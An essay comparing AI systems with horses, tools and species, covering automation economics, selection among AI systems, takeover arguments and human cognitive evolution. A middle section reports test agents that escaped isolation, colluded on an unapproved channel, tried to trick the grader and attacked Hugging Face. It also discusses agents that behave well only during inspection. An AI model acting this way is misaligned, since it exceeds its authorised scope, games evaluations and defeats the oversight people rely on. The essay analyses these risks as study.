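Cheaper goods can help workers, who can live on a lower wage if food costs less. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this did not save the horses. Tim H suspects that the other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter and the farmer's time, fell much less.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks people are safer than horses were. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok 2025) argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, meaning they were better by about the same factor at every task. AI is far better than people at some tasks and only a little better, or worse, at others, so people and AI systems can gain a lot by specialising. Tabarrok concedes that specialising raises how much people produce but not necessarily their wages, because AI could make those products so abundant that their price falls faster than people's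 output rises.

Tabarrok's account of horses does not fit the early tractor very well. The tractor was good at ploughing but useless for weeding row crops, and for decades many farmers kept a tractor for some jobs and a team of horses for others. Olmstead and Rhode consider these mixed farms an important stage between all-horse and all-tractor farming. Horses were imperfect substitutes for engines until engineers removed the tractor's limitations one by one. Tabarrok's argument that people will not be replaced as horses were holds only as long as AI's abilities remain uneven.

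### What people can do that horses could not

People can learn new work and use new tools. Tabarrok says farmers still earn a good living although food has become much cheaper, because machines let each farmer produce much more, whereas a horse cannot drive a tractor. This difference is real but smaller than it seems. Horses also took on new work, moving from coaches to station deliveries when the railways came, and canals made them far more productive. These changes protected them until a machine could do the new work too.

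People also create demand, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee doubt that this alone will keep them employed, since demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century and horses were still replaced. They put more weight on the fact that people often want to deal with other people. Customers return to a bar for the hospitality, and counsellors form bonds with their clients. Horses have kept some work in racing and pony rides for a similar reason. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee say there may not be enough such work for everyone who needs a wage.

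People can also own the machines that replace their labour. Leontief described an Iowa farm family whose machines did most of the work that the family and its horses used to do. The family probably earned no more from its labour than it had fifty years earlier, but it lived much better because it owned the machines. Most of its neighbours from the 1930s had left farming. People would have the same protection from AI only if they owned some of it, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite an estimate that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014. One remedy they suggest is a public fund like Alaska's, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and paid each eligible resident $1,884 that year.

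A fund like that needs political support, and people can vote for it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee list voting among the differences between people and horses that Leontief missed, but he had made the point himself. Leontief (1979) wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that "human beings are not horses", because people can reason and, in a democracy, vote. In 1983 he joked that if horses had been able to join a party, Congress might have paid to keep 20 million of them at pasture. He proposed shorter working hours and payments to make up for lost wages. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can revolt if governments ignore them.

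Even if capital and votes did not keep people in work, they could still give them an income, which would be a much better outcome than horses had. But this protection assumes that the machines remain property and that governments can still decide what happens to the wealth the machines produce.

Nobody had to question that assumption with engines, because an engine has no aims of its own. Farmers decided to replace their horses, and a farmer who regretted buying a tractor could stop using it. Humans had also controlled horses for thousands of years before the first tractor, so engines took away the horses' work but not their independence. An AI system that took over most human jobs could still be a tool like the tractor, with its owners deciding whether to use it. A system that pursued aims of its own might resist its owners' attempts to stop using it.

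## What would make an AI system more like a species than a tool

Having aims is one of several properties that separate a species such as ours from a tractor. Six of them bear on the comparison with AI:

- Pursuing goals across situations: it works towards the same outcome when conditions change, and finds new means when the usual ones fail.
- Generality: it can handle many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones.
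- Copying itself: it makes more of its own kind without someone else doing the work.
- Inheritance with selection: new members resemble earlier ones but vary, and some variants spread more than others.
- Passing on knowledge: what one member learns can reach the others.
- Surviving without its makers: it would carry on if the people who built it or look after it stopped.

Humans have all six. Many other things have some of them, and these make useful test cases.

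The computer scientist Stuart Russell defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, including robots, software and corporations. A thermostat is an agent by this definition because it measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off. The definition suits the design of AI systems but is too broad to separate a species from a tool. A thermostat has only one way of warming the room, so if someone leaves a window open, it will run the boiler all night.

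A virus has no general abilities and learns nothing, but it copies itself inside a host's cells, evolves quickly, and can kill millions of people. So something can be dangerous and out of control without being a capable agent.

Domestic animals are closer to us. A cow looks for food, protects her calf and passes on her genes, but farmers decide which cows breed. Pigs and cats often do well if they escape, while the heaviest breeds of turkey cannot mate without human help.

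A company is the hardest case to classify. It pursues profit as markets change, takes on almost any kind of work, opens branches, trains new staff and often outlives its founders. Rivals copy its successful methods. But it consists of people, and if they all left, only property and paperwork would remain. A company staffed mainly by AI agents would depend on people much less.

| | Goals across situations | Generality | Copies itself | Inheritance with selection | Passes on knowledge | Survives without its makers |
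|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Only as a product | No | No |
| Virus | No | No | Yes, in a host | Yes | No | Yes, given hosts |
| Domestic animal | Yes | Limited | Yes, sometimes with help | Yes, but people choose | A little | Some do |
| Company | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | Yes | Not without staff |
| AI agent in 2026 | Within a task | Broad but uneven | Parts of the job, in tests | Yes, but people mostly choose | Yes, mostly through developers | No |

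### What AI agents did in July 2026

The most striking evidence that AI agents pursue goals as conditions change comes from the attack on Hugging Face. The agents broke into the company's systems while OpenAI was testing them on a set of computer-security tasks. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, investigated at OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved.

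In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They formed large teams to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several others.

TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that several of the agents' joint projects aimed to get a better score by tricking the program that marked the test. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told the site that researchers had essentially triggered the incident by setting about 200 impossible tasks, which the agents tried to get around rather than simply fail. OpenAI accepted that agents without proper safeguards can take dangerous actions "that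 no human directed".

Unlike a thermostat, the agents looked for other routes when the intended one was closed, and they cooperated to use them. But their goal came from the test, and a high score on a test is a narrow aim compared with any animal's. The attack therefore supports only the conclusion that agents can act far outside their authorised scope without any ambition to outlive or rule people. Supporters of the normal-technology view can still call these agents tools, but the result is awkward for that view because people did not keep control of the agents.

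The agents in the incident also passed on knowledge without a developer's help. They exchanged about 70,000 messages and files, so one agent's discovery could spread to the whole group. But this knowledge is easily lost, because the notes and messages an agent uses while it works usually don't change its underlying model. The next agent starts without that knowledge unless someone saves the record or trains a later model on it.

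### Copies and the hardware they need

A language model is a computer file, so anyone who has the file can copy it in minutes. An agent would have a much harder time copying itself. It would need to obtain its own file, which developers guard, then find and pay for powerful computers, install the copy and keep it running without anyone shutting it down.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has given agents separate parts of this job to do in controlled conditions. It found that they were getting better at some parts, but judged that they were unlikely to succeed in the real world at the time.

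An agent's success rate on the individual steps of a job can be a poor guide to its success rate on the whole job. Suppose a job has five steps and an agent has a 60% chance of completing each one. If the chances are independent, it will complete all five only 8% of the time. At 90% a step, it will complete all five 59% of the time. Raising the success rate on each step by half therefore makes the agent more than seven times as likely to complete the job. Low success rates in the real world are reassuring about today's agents, but those rates could rise quickly.

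People can already make many copies of an AI system, and some expect this to cause a sudden jump in AI's effects. AI Impacts sets out one version of the argument. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so when training ends, the developer will have enough hardware to run a large number of copies. For example, if training used 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten, the developer could run 10,000 copies that day.

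AI Impacts replies, as it does for other software, that the developer could have filled the same chips with copies of the previous model. This reply fits the present situation well because slightly worse models are already in wide use. It would fit less well if a new model were the first that people could trust to do a whole job alone, because copies of the older model would not have been doing that job.

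This reply addresses only the argument about speed. Even if the number of AI workers grew slowly to ten billion, people would still have to live with that many.

The clearest difference between today's AI systems and a wild species such as rats is that people can stop the AI systems from running. Every copy of a model needs chips and electricity, which people own, and developers have paused models and withdrawn them from use.

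That control could weaken even if no AI system ever escaped. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks describes a future in which agents become so involved in power grids, finance and people's private lives that switching them off would do great harm. He thinks some agents might encourage this, though people can also become dependent on a machine that does nothing to encourage it. Once American farmers had replaced most of their horses with tractors, giving up the tractors for a season would have meant a disastrous harvest. An off switch gives people little control if using it would do that much harm, whether the machine is a tool or an agent.

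### Selection among AI systems

As Hendrycks explains, evolution by natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones and that some variants spread faster, so it can happen without genes. Web browsers meet these conditions. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow and incompatible with many websites, Chrome spread, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. Browsers don't reproduce, but engineers carried features from one version to the next by keeping what worked and changing the rest.

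AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt old models to new jobs, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse data, designs and training methods that worked before. Hendrycks argues that competition will decide which systems spread, and that it will tend to favour selfish ones. Suppose some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. The second group of agents has more options, so it will sometimes do better. Developers who carefully build well-behaved agents could therefore lose the market to less careful competitors.

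A trait with a small advantage can spread through a population if there are many rounds of selection. Suppose strict agents always obey the law and loose agents break it when they can get away with it. Loose agents make their owners a little more money, so each has 10% more successors than a strict agent. If loose agents begin as 1% of the total, they will make up about half after 48 rounds and 99% after 96. With one round a year this takes almost a century, but with one a week it takes less than two years. This is why Hendrycks counts generations instead of years.

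But suppose inspectors find and remove a tenth of the loose agents in every round. Each loose agent now has 0.99 times as many successors as a strict one (1.1 × 0.9), so the loose agents slowly disappear. Farmers use selection in much the same way when they breed calm cattle, and they can do so because they can see which animals are calm. Hendrycks points out that an AI product can spread by appearing useful even if it isn't. Similarly, a loose agent that behaved well during inspections would keep its advantage.

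Selection also depends on variety. If one trustworthy company supplied almost all the world's AI, its researchers' intentions would shape most agents. Hendrycks thinks this is very unlikely, since armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI. He also expects agents to improve and spread gradually, so his argument does not depend on a sudden jump.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed often counts, as would a tractor that replaced farm workers. Selection is very likely to favour AI systems that spread, but it will favour deceiving people or seeking power only if such behaviour helps them spread. Customers, courts and inspectors all affect whether it does.

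### The gorilla problem

People often use gorillas to make the argument about stakes. Campanella (2024) writes that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise, by pure chance, to the human line about ten million years ago. The two species share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. Gorillas are far stronger than we are, but their survival now depends largely on what we decide. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* credits Russell with the term "gorilla problem" for the worry that humans could end up in the same position relative to AI.

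The argument starts from the claim that humans control other species because we are more capable. Transpolitica says that technology such as spears and tranquilliser guns, our numbers, and our cunning stop stronger animals from overwhelming us. However, AI Impacts notes the objection that humans may dominate because we can share and store knowledge rather than because individuals are so clever, and Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on our tools. If so, a single brilliant machine would be less of a threat than the argument suggests, though a large group of AI systems that shared everything they learned might be a greater one.

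The next premise is that people could build AI more capable than themselves. As AI Impacts observes, a calculator already beats everyone at arithmetic without dominating anyone, so the premise needs a more precise definition of "capable". Richard Ngo offers one in *AGI safety from first principles*. Humans control the world because we can coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and Ngo expects AI to become better than us at the kinds of tasks that let us keep that control. This definition excludes the calculator but not a system that could run companies, plan military campaigns and do research.

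The gorilla comparison gives the least support to the final premise, that greater capability could give AI the same control over us. Humans succeeded through both intelligence and what *AGI safety from first principles* calls a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". A very capable AI system without such a drive might answer every question people asked and never try to gain anything for itself.

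Ngo thinks training could produce something like this drive. Many training environments reward systems for pursuing goals, and a goal learned on small tasks may sometimes grow in scope. People would struggle to make such goals match their own, because human wishes are complicated and the methods for shaping an AI's goals are still inadequate. Hendrycks describes a route that depends less on such a drive, in which people gradually hand control to AI. In his example, a company asks an AI system to write advertisements and checks each one. After a year without mistakes it stops checking, then asks for whole campaigns, and later gives the system a bank account and the power to hire people. If companies that do this grow faster, their competitors must do the same or fail.

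The attack on Hugging Face gives both accounts some support. Agents pursued a goal by means that nobody wanted, but the goal was small and they did not control anything important for long. The attack is much better evidence that AI systems can get out of human control than that they will want to remain outside it.

People also have an advantage over AI systems that gorillas never had over humans. They design the systems, choose what values to train into them and own their power supply. Russell proposes using this advantage to build machines that are uncertain about what people really want, which he argues would make them more controllable and deferential. The fate of gorillas shows how vulnerable a less capable species can be, but not how a species would behave if people had designed it with care.

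Ngo responds to such doubts by arguing that a plausible danger this large deserves serious work. *AGI safety from first principles* borrows an analogy from Russell in which humanity receives a message that aliens will land within a century. People should prepare even though the message might be false or the aliens might be friendly. Ngo adds that this reasoning should not apply to very small chances. If the real probability of catastrophe were far below 1%, he thinks the argument would probably contain some basic confusion, which people should clear up first.

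### Tools, people and services

In *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 essay for the *New Yorker*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argues that people should think of AI as a tool, not a creature. He sees a language model as a new way for people to collaborate, because it recombines what people have written. He thinks that talking about AI as a new being hides the people whose work went into it and makes the technology harder to manage well.

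Lanier is right that people are responsible for these systems. People chose the tasks in OpenAI's test and the safeguards around it, and calling the agents a new species does not excuse anyone. But the origin of a system's abilities does not determine how it behaves. Everything a company does comes from people, yet it can pursue profit in ways most of its staff dislike. A model built entirely from human writing could likewise pursue a goal none of the writers had.

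Suleyman, who once suggested the metaphor of a digital species, has since argued against building AI that seems to be a person. In an August 2025 essay, he warned that some people would demand rights for systems that appear conscious, and he urged companies to build AI that serves people without pretending to be a person. His proposal mostly concerns how AI appears, so it does not answer the argument about stakes. An agent with a mechanical manner could still evade its restrictions. The proposal does address one danger that Hendrycks raises, that people might sympathize with AI systems with human traits so much that governments forbid switching them off.

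In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler makes the most detailed case for treating even superintelligent AI as a tool. He argues that people who picture advanced AI as a mind unknowingly borrow assumptions from biology. An animal exists continuously as an individual, learns from its own experience, develops from within and pursues goals in the wider world. An AI system need not do any of this. A translation service, for example, can run only when someone needs it, learn from data gathered in many places, change only when engineers update it and do nothing but translate.

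Drexler expects such services to multiply until they can do every kind of mental work, including developing new services. Together they would be superintelligent, but no single agent would be in charge. If a customer distrusted one service, another could criticise its plans. A service could also get better at its task without acquiring broader goals. He points out that perfecting a racing car does not make it good at carrying passengers.

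The industry has only partly followed this plan. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reply written more than four years later, the author recalls getting the impression from the report that developers would train a separate model for each task, though Drexler may not have intended this. Developers now usually train one general model and adapt it to many jobs. Companies still sell AI as a service and run copies on demand, as Drexler expected. But the general model behind the service has more abilities than any single job requires, and companies also sell it as an agent that chooses its own steps.

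He also argued that developers could easily prevent AI systems from conspiring, for example by building systems that each perform one fixed function and so cannot negotiate with each other. OpenAI's agents were not built this way. They could adapt their plans and exchange messages, and the attempt to isolate them failed. The incident is strong evidence against relying on isolation alone, but it does not show that fixed-function systems would fail.

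Drexler accepted that people could combine services into agents, and that agents might emerge unintentionally, since evolution had produced powerful agents from simpler ancestors. He never claimed that services would be safe by default, but he expected researchers to see many harmful interactions between them and learn from these before any system took over the world. Cotra is less confident that there will be time. She calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and says it "might be the last one we get".

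## How humans came to dominate other species

The argument about speed starts from the claims that human brains differ only a little from those of other apes, and that this small difference quickly made humans far more powerful. Evidence from brain tissue and fossils supports the first claim fairly well. Support for the second depends on how we define power and the point from which we measure the time it took.

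### Seven million years of brains and tools

Hominins are the species on our side of the split from the ancestors of chimpanzees, which happened about seven million years ago. Most of the tool dates below come from *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012), and most of the brain volumes come from two reviews, *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

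| Years ago | What appeared | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 million | First hominins | About 350 ml |
| 3.4–3.1 million | Oldowan tools, which are sharp flakes struck from a stone | About 450 ml (*Australopithecus*) |
| 1.8 million | Symmetrical hand axes | Roughly 900 ml (*Homo erectus*) |
| 300,000 | Wooden spears, dwellings with hearths, *Homo sapiens* | 1,350–1,500 ml (*Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals) |
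| 90,000–65,000 | Barbed bone points, shell ornaments and abstract art in Africa | Same range |
| 45,000–35,000 | Standardised tool kits, needles, ritual burials | About 1,500 ml |
| About 12,000 | Farming | Slightly smaller |
| About 250 | Industry | Slightly smaller |

The start of toolmaking is uncertain because the oldest tools found so far are probably not the first ones made. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates the start from the dates of known sites, which gives the Oldowan range in the table. If the calculation includes finds from Lomekwi 3, a site in Kenya, the estimate for the first flaked stone tools is about 3.9 million years ago.

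Hominin brains grew roughly fourfold over the whole period. At a constant rate, that is a doubling every 3.3 million years, or growth of about 0.0005% per generation. By Hanson's figures, this was still about ten times as fast as the largest animal brains had grown before humans.

### How different is a human brain?

For a long time, researchers explained human intelligence by the size of our brains relative to our bodies. A human brain is about seven times as large as they would expect for a mammal of our weight, and three times as large as for a primate of our weight. But capuchin monkeys have larger brains relative to their bodies than gorillas do, and they do worse on tests of mental ability.

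In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) argued for counting neurons instead. Textbooks generally gave the human total as 100 billion, but when her laboratory asked senior neuroscientists for the source of this number, none could name one. Her method turns a piece of brain into a uniform liquid in which the cell nuclei float freely. Researchers then count the nuclei in small samples and work out how many belonged to neurons.

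The counts showed that brains of the same size can have very different numbers of neurons. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as large, because the neurons get bigger too, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about ten or eleven times as large. A rodent brain as heavy as ours would have about 12 billion neurons. Ours has about 86 billion, almost exactly what she would expect for a primate brain of its size, so she calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain. She predicts 28 billion for a chimpanzee, about a third of the human number.

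A threefold difference is modest, given that brain size varies about 100,000-fold across mammals. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the chimpanzee figure is a prediction and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts the human total anywhere from 61 to 99 billion neurons. The ratio could be anywhere from about twofold to a little over threefold.

Herculano-Houzel proposed that our abilities might come simply from having more neurons than any other animal. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she predicted that the human total would be the largest on Earth. A year later, her own team disproved this in *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), counting 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. However, 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that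 helps control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain had only about 6 billion, whereas *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of 16 billion for the human cerebral cortex alone. The number of neurons in the cortex is now a better candidate than the total for explaining human abilities.

Even a perfect count of neurons would not show how they connect, and two brains with the same number could differ greatly in what they can learn. The counts support the claim that a human brain is a larger version of a familiar type, but they do not rule out a small change in its organisation that mattered a great deal.

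### Did brains grow in jumps?

Fossil skulls can show how fast brains grew, but the averages for each species can be misleading. Suppose three species lived one after another, with average brain volumes of 500, 700 and 900 ml. Each species may have kept the same brain size for as long as it existed, with all the growth happening when a new species appeared. But the averages would be the same if brains grew from 400 to 600 ml within the first species, from 600 to 800 within the second and from 800 to 1,000 within the third.

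Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, separated changes within species from differences between species. They collected brain volumes for 285 fossil hominins and split each skull's age into the average age of its species and the skull's difference from that average. After they allowed for body weight and for how closely the species were related, only the difference from the average predicted brain size. Within a species, later individuals tended to have larger brains. The number of times a lineage had split into new species made no significant difference.

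They conclude that brain growth was gradual but accelerating. It was slow in early species such as *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in later ones and fastest in Neanderthals. The earlier study *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that brain growth accelerated.

The data have large gaps. Püschel and colleagues had no estimate of body weight for 184 of the skulls, so they drew plausible values at random from related fossils. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different values, dates and family trees, and also tried other ways of assigning skulls to species. The result did not change substantially.

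*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reaches a different conclusion from the same general record. It agrees that later hominins generally had much larger brains, but finds long periods without growth "remarkably often", both in single regions and across Africa, Europe and Asia. Part of the disagreement comes from how few fossils there are. If 285 skulls were spread evenly over seven million years, there would be about one every 25,000 years, so a burst of growth lasting a few thousand years could look instantaneous or leave no trace. The two accounts differ on whether growth was smooth, but in both, brains passed through many intermediate sizes, and nothing in the record resembles a single leap from an ape's brain to a human one.

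### When did people start to build on earlier inventions?

Many animals have culture, in that they learn habits from each other. Researchers have identified 39 such traditions among chimpanzees, including ways of grooming and using tools. Human culture is cumulative, meaning each generation improves on the knowledge it inherits. Some researchers add a stricter condition, quoted in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, that the results must be things nobody could have invented alone.

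That condition is hard to check for very old tools. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the dates of African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make stone tools. They therefore probably passed the skill on, but they could have done so for a million years without improving it, and a clever individual might have been able to reinvent it.

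One way to look for improvement is to measure how complicated the tools were to make. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* describes toolmaking as a set of nested tasks. Striking an Oldowan flake involves four levels. Late hand-axe makers needed six, because they first prepared the spot where the blow would land.

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene*, applied a similar idea to the whole stone tool record. They counted the steps needed to make each kind of tool and compared the counts with those for tools made by other primates and by modern people with no training in stoneworking. Until about 600,000 years ago, hominin tools took no more than about seven steps, which is close to what untrained people manage. After that, some took as many as 18. Paige and Perreault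 therefore date the start of cumulative culture to around 600,000 years ago.

Other evidence fits a date in that period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when toolmakers began gluing stone points to wooden shafts. Modern learners find such tools very hard to make just by watching others. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* interprets certain hand axes found in Israel and elsewhere as signs of cumulative culture before the end of the Acheulian, an early stone-tool period. But many archaeologists believe *Homo erectus* already benefited from cumulative culture, which would put its start at about 1.8 million years ago.

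Complexity is also an imperfect test. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that researchers often cite studies that measured something else, such as the number of important scientific contributions, as evidence that technology becomes more complex. A better tool can even be simpler. Counting steps can miss skills that leave no stone artifacts, such as weaving or tracking animals.

The most dramatic change in the archaeological record came 45,000 to 35,000 years ago, when needles, carved bone, elaborate shelters and ritual burials became common. Some archaeologists called this the "human revolution", and some attributed it to a late change in the brain. But McBrearty and Brooks argued in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) that most of these behaviours had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at different times and places. The change looks sudden in Europe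 partly because *Homo sapiens* already had many of these skills when it arrived there. Lewis and Laland date barbed bone points, ornaments and abstract art to between 90,000 and 65,000 years ago, which supports this account. If a single genetic change had produced modern behaviour, its effects should not have appeared piecemeal over such a long period.

### When did humans pull ahead?

The clearest jumps are in measures of human impact on the rest of the world. Many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas disappeared after people arrived, though researchers still dispute how much climate contributed. The human population was probably a few million when farming began, reached about one billion around 1800, and now exceeds eight billion. These were lasting increases in the rate of growth, like those between Hanson's growth modes, rather than one-time jumps above a steady trend.

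The largest gains in human power, from farming and industry, came after human brains had stopped growing larger, and probably without much change in the brain at all. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, and no one farmed for about the first 96% of the time since. The people who built the first factories had, if anything, slightly smaller brains than their ancestors of 40,000 years ago.

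This makes the word "quickly" ambiguous. Compared with the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees, 300,000 years is short, and other animals had little time to adapt to what humans could do. But for the people living through it, almost nothing changed for thousands of generations. The second premise is true on an evolutionary timescale, but the human brain at most made farms, cities and engines possible, so the delay needs another explanation.

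### Comparing toddlers with apes

One explanation is that humans are unusually good at learning from each other. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested this explanation in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk a little but had not yet been to school.

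Some tasks were about the physical world. The child or ape had to track a hidden reward after it moved, judge which of two amounts was larger, or choose a tool that would work. The others were social, such as copying how someone opened a tube, following a person's gaze, and working out what someone was trying to do.

| | Physical tasks: average correct | Social tasks: average correct |
|---|---|---|
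| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks but scored about twice as high on social ones. If the human advantage were a general increase in intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for learning from others, and that these skills later let children acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge.

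The comparison has weaknesses. The experimenters were human, which may have lowered the apes' scores on social tasks, since only the children were dealing with their own species. The children had also spent more than two years among adults who talked to them and taught them. And human brains mature slowly, so a difference in general intelligence might show up only later. A human adult would easily beat a chimpanzee at most physical puzzles, but the test cannot show how much of that lead comes from teaching and how much from brain maturation. The test is good evidence that social learning comes early in human development, but weaker evidence that nothing else separates us from apes.

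### How accurate copying lets knowledge build up

Learning from others preserves a skill only if the copies are good enough. Suppose someone invents a way of making a fish hook and each person who knows it teaches one other person. The learner gets it right with probability *p*, and if the learner gets it wrong, the skill is lost. The inventor certainly has the skill, the next person has it with probability *p*, the one after that with probability *p*², and so on. The average length of the chain is therefore:

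1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *p*)

With 90% accuracy, the skill reaches ten people on average, counting the inventor, and with 95% it reaches twenty. This small gain in accuracy doubles the number of people reached because it halves the chance of losing the skill at each step.

A longer life gives people more chances to improve the skill. Suppose each person with the skill also has a 5% chance of inventing an improved version, which then starts its own chain.

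| Accuracy of copying | Average number of people in a chain | Improved versions per chain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 20 | 1 |
| 98% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 5 |

At 90% accuracy, each version leaves half a successor on average, so the family of inventions dies out. At 98%, each leaves two and a half, and the number of inventions can multiply. The threshold in this example is 95%. Each inventor has the same 5% chance of a new idea in both cases.

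Lewis and Laland simulated a more realistic version. Their group starts with two of ten possible basic skills. At every step, the group invents another basic skill, combines two skills it already has, modifies one or loses one. Less useful skills are more likely to disappear. The simulation runs for 5,000 steps, and the researchers repeated it ten times for each combination of settings. They used the rate of loss to represent the accuracy of copying, because accurately copied skills last longer, and did not simulate individual learners.

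Culture built up only when losses made up half of all events or less, with a little growth at exactly half and far more at 40%. The rate of loss explained 75% of the variation in how rich the culture became, the rate of combining skills explained 30%, and the rate of inventing new ones had no significant effect. (The percentages come from separate calculations, so they can add up to more than 100.) Lewis and Laland conclude that accurate copying matters most, and that a modest improvement in it could have started cumulative culture without a major change in the brain.

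The threshold falls at one half because every step in the simulation either adds a skill or removes one. The group loses skills overall when more than half the steps are losses. If only 40% are losses, it has a net gain of about 20 skills in every 100 steps. A lower rate of loss also meant a higher rate of creation in this design, so Lewis and Laland ran a second set of simulations in which each rate could vary separately. Loss still mattered most, though modifying skills now mattered more than combining them.

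A bigger problem is that nobody has measured how accurately members of each species copy one another, as Lewis and Laland admit. Their model shows that a small difference in accuracy could produce a large difference in culture, but not that humans and chimpanzees were on opposite sides of a threshold.

Experiments give the idea partial support. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, groups of people asked to improve objects such as baskets and paper aeroplanes are more likely to build on each other's work if they can teach or talk. Larger groups and those in which only some members are in contact also do better. But *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports an experiment in which tools improved without especially accurate copying, and teaching was useful but not essential. Modern adults may need less help than early hominins did, because they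 bring a lifetime of other knowledge to the experiment.

Accurate copying would also have been hard to evolve. An animal gains little from learning well if its companions know little worth learning. In the simulations behind *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, large brains and social learning evolved readily once copying was more than 85% accurate, if most animals already learned from each other. When most of them began by learning alone, accuracy had to be close to 100%. This could explain why many species have traditions but only humans have built satellites. Several abilities could have helped our ancestors overcome this barrier. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists paying attention to the same thing together, understanding what others know, tolerance of others, and language, with deliberate teaching becoming more elaborate later.

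The cultural explanation also accounts for the long delay before farming. Knowledge accumulates slowly at first because there is little to build on, and a small or scattered population can lose skills as fast as it gains them. People with fully modern brains could therefore have lived for hundreds of thousands of years before their accumulated knowledge had dramatic effects.

### Why larger brains were worth their cost

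Eliezer Yudkowsky gives more weight to changes in the brain. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from the fact that brains use a lot of energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy by his figure, and a quarter by Herculano-Houzel's. That energy could have gone into muscle or the immune system instead, so natural selection should favour a larger brain only if the extra tissue improves an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing at least as much as the alternatives would.

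He then considers a mutation that lets a brain do the same work with less tissue. If the animal is already clever enough to outwit the deer it hunts, and further cleverness adds little, its descendants should evolve smaller brains to save energy. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better mental "algorithms", his word for the way a brain processes information, had made each extra bit of brain more valuable. Economists see a similar effect in lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light in total.

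To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the nth 100 ml of brain brings an animal 12/n extra units of food a day, so the first brings 12, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3. If every 100 ml uses 3 units a day, brains should settle at about 400 ml, since a fifth portion would use more food than it brought in. If better algorithms then make the whole brain four times as useful, the sixteenth portion brings in 3 units, so brains can grow to 1,600 ml before extra tissue uses more food than it provides.

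But the same growth could happen with no change in algorithms. If food became so much easier to get that the effective burden of each 100 ml fell from 3 units to 0.75, the best size would again be 1,600 ml. As a real example, Herculano-Houzel thinks that fire may have made it possible to feed the largest human brains, because cooking makes food quicker to eat and releases more of its energy. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that humans added to the brain of an orangutan-sized ancestor need about 360 kilocalories a day, which great apes would struggle to find in their diet.

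Culture could also have made brain tissue more valuable, because a larger memory is more useful to someone surrounded by skills worth remembering. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* treats this as the main cause of brain growth. Püschel and colleagues note that the acceleration they found is what would result from a feedback loop in which more knowledge makes larger brains more useful and larger brains can hold more knowledge.

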